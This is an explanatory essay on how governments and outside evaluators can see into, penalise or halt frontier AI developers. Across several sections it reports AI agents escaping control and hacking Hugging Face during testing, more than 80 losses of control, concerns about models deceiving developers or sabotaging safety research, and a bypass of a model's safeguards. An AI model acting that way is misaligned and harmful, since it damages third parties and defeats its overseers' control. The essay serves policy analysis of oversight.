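Suppose the company that gave its review committee the authority to stop the hiring tool later ignores the committee and sells a version with a ratio of 60%. An auditor who could read the test results would find out, and a regulator could fine the company. But the tool would stay on sale until the company withdrew it, unless an outsider could order it off the market.

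The table sorts the main arrangements for frontier AI by these powers.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Can they punish a broken rule? | Can they order a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks, serious incidents, summaries of internal risks | Yes, up to $1 million per violation | Not under the law itself |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not on safety grounds |
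| EU AI Act, fines possible since August 2026 | Company documents, and the model itself on request | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for sales in the EU |
| METR's access at Anthropic, October 2026 | Much of what an employee sees | Only through publicity | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Only through publicity | No |
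| White House accord, deadlines set in December 2026 | Whatever each company shows its auditor | No | No |
| US export controls, used in June 2026 | Nothing extra | Only for breaking export law | Yes, in effect |

### What does California's law require?

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier safety framework, according to the text reproduced by AGORA (2025), a database of AI laws. A developer that breaks its own framework can therefore face a penalty, but only the state's attorney general can sue to impose one.

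The law requires a company's framework to describe its capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. But the law leaves the contents largely to the company and sets no minimum, so a company could comply with the law by writing a framework that never requires it to stop anything.

Under SB 53, a company can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the change. It may even encourage companies to write vague rules, because the state would find it harder to prove that a company had broken a vague rule than a precise one.

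The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. Amendments cut it from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A $1 million fine would hardly deter a chief executive from releasing a valuable model, although the publicity might.

SB 53 does more to help outsiders see what developers are doing. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. That duty covers models like Anthropic's Model 2, which customers never see. The public can't read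 these reports, but from 2027 the office must publish yearly totals without naming companies.

The law also bars a developer from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A rule like this would help in disputes over why someone was dismissed, such as those at Google and OpenAI.

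However, "covered" employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed the protection, and the Assembly's analysis confirms that contractors lost protection. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, so a researcher like Korbak could not rely on it for conversations with METR.

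### What do New York and the European Union add?

New York's original RAISE Act went further. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required a yearly independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended version of March 2026 dropped both provisions. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the New York and California laws, also notes that New York removed its whistleblower section and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

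New York's law is close to California's SB 53 but stricter in a few ways. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which California's emergency office generally can't. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement could keep an unregistered developer out of the state, but it doesn't let officials reject a model because it is dangerous.

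Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The European Union has all three powers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission can demand documents and examine models. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which for a large company is far more than any American state can demand. The Commission can require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine those that refuse.

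A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to set an acceptable level of risk in advance and to go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. As in California, the company largely sets its own standard, but a European regulator can question whether it is good enough. The EU also protects more whistleblowers, because its general whistleblowing directive covers contractors and former employees too. That directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

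The EU's power to halt applies to models on the European market, so it may not reach a model that an American company trains and uses only in the United States. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the Act's rules for ordinary high-risk products, which would cover the hiring tool, until December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

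### Has anyone enforced these rules?

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the model's safety report. Proving a violation becomes much harder if a company can explain, when it releases a model, what its rule meant.

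The break-in at Hugging Face in July exposed a different gap. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily because it fell outside SB 53's reporting rules. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident that could kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer, except during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called the gap a mistake.

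OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or testing. It proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition covers the accident OpenAI had just had but might miss others.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August without waiting for an amendment and served a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its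 own internal policies.

A court has yet to rule on these allegations. But the lawsuit asks for an injunction as well as penalties, so a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, or conceivably to stop some tests. General laws may therefore give California a way to halt work, which SB 53 doesn't.

The case also shows how hard it is to investigate a company that resists. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the accusation that OpenAI had withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". Even so, according to the complaint, the investigation led OpenAI to admit that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

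### Could Washington override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws for a Justice Department task force to challenge, but Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) listed this task as overdue in April.

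An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January.

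Supporters of the state laws see them partly as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, argues that governments know too little to write detailed rules and could write better ones using what companies disclose. It also warns that California still needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller incident reports. If Congress overrode these laws without requiring similar disclosures, outsiders would lose much of the evidence before they could use it.

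### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders now work inside AI developers with the companies' consent. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the non-profit that had investigated its summer incidents, nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR employees' reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

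OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (mid-November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR's access at Anthropic looks more useful for finding a problem that nobody has thought to look for, because an assessor with an agreed scope can miss whatever lies outside it. Six people who can go almost anywhere an employee can might have heard about the training that Anthropic discarded in February long before the public did. But OpenAI's four organisations bring a wider range of skills, and a company would find it harder to dismiss the same criticism from several of them.

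Delaying a publication could matter more than redacting it. Even a few days' delay would have made a warning about the short-lived GPT-4o update useless to the public.

Neither company has announced that these evaluators can stop a release. Anthropic's comparison with banks fails here because a bank examiner works for an agency that can restrict the bank's business, while METR is there because Anthropic allows it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the faults testers find.

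An evaluator's report could still lead to a penalty. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken its own policy, California's attorney general could use the report in a case under SB 53. The state might otherwise never learn of the breach, and Anthropic would face only embarrassment if the law did not exist. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would make embedded evaluators compulsory, so a company could no longer remove them after a bad report.

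### The White House auditors

The federal government has so far relied on promises from AI companies. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it.

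The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by that date.

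Outsiders will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor on time. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Each company will also pay its auditor and write its own minimum standards, so a favourable audit may show only that the company met low standards. Microsoft, which made the broadest promise to pause in its own framework, has not signed the pledges.

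### How did the government shut off two models in June?

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine new models before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final order cut the review period to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier version. The process was voluntary, and the order explicitly created no licensing or approval requirement, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

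The same month, the government stopped two models anyway. It used its powers over exports of sensitive technology to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

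Anthropic said in a statement, reproduced in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, previously known software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find them without a bypass. Senior staff went to Washington to settle what the company called a misunderstanding. The shutdown was temporary, and in November Anthropic released successors to both models.

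No other arrangement described here had stopped a leading model so quickly, but this one lacked most of what makes a halt fair. Anthropic says the letter it received explained neither the danger nor how to remove it, whereas a drug company facing an FDA clinical hold is told both. The officials may have had good reasons that they couldn't reveal, and a flaw in a powerful hacking tool can justify acting before anyone has written a full explanation, but they could have provided one within days.

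A government could also misuse such a power. Anthropic had recently been in a public dispute with the Department of War over Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In its statement, Anthropic did not accuse the government of retaliating, but an official who can stop a model without giving reasons could use that power to win an unrelated argument. The federal centre that tests AI models might provide more neutral evidence if it were independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

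### Should a government be able to block training?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks outsiders can make a company keep to its stopping rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block training that is too risky. Existing American laws deal mainly with disclosure, and the June directive cut off access to finished models. A power to block training could apply to models still in development, as OpenAI's were when they broke into Hugging Face.

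It would also be harder to use well. Officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, relying largely on forecasts from the company that wants to build it. If they demanded proof of danger, they would probably act too late. If they stopped every run that might be dangerous, they could block useful research for no benefit.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws and required no licence for evaluators. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise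 enough" and promised to rewrite it.

After June, Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. But "imminent" danger is a poor trigger for stopping training, because a model that is months from completion rarely poses one. A law could instead let officials order a short pause based on written evidence and give the company a quick appeal to a court. Training would stay paused while the court decided.

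Critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules mainly to help itself. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for instance by making compliance too expensive for small rivals. After Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the challenge and also reports the argument that slowing down would let China catch up. Sacks repeated the charge of capture after Amodei's November essay.

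Anthropic has since met part of that challenge by delaying its next training run. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX, which compete with Anthropic, also backed Amodei's September call. Their support makes a scheme to benefit Anthropic alone less likely, but established companies could still share an interest in keeping newcomers out. Whether a law would help them do so depends largely on which companies it covers. SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, and a power to block only the most advanced training would first affect the leading companies, including Anthropic.

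The October bill fits Sacks's charge better than the November proposal does, because it would have protected Anthropic from regulators by overriding some state laws and making a federal block hard to obtain. The November proposal would let a government stop Anthropic's own training. It would be strange for a company to request that if it only wanted an advantage, unless it expected to have a large say in how officials used the power.

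California lawmakers introduced several AI bills on 7 December. One would place independent safety auditors inside the leading developers, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Another, SB 27, would limit how much computing power companies spend on AI research and delay their use of new models for that research. It could also cap how fast AI capabilities advance, with the state deciding how the limits change. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bills, Mowshowitz (2026) supports SB 27 but would not have supported it a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.
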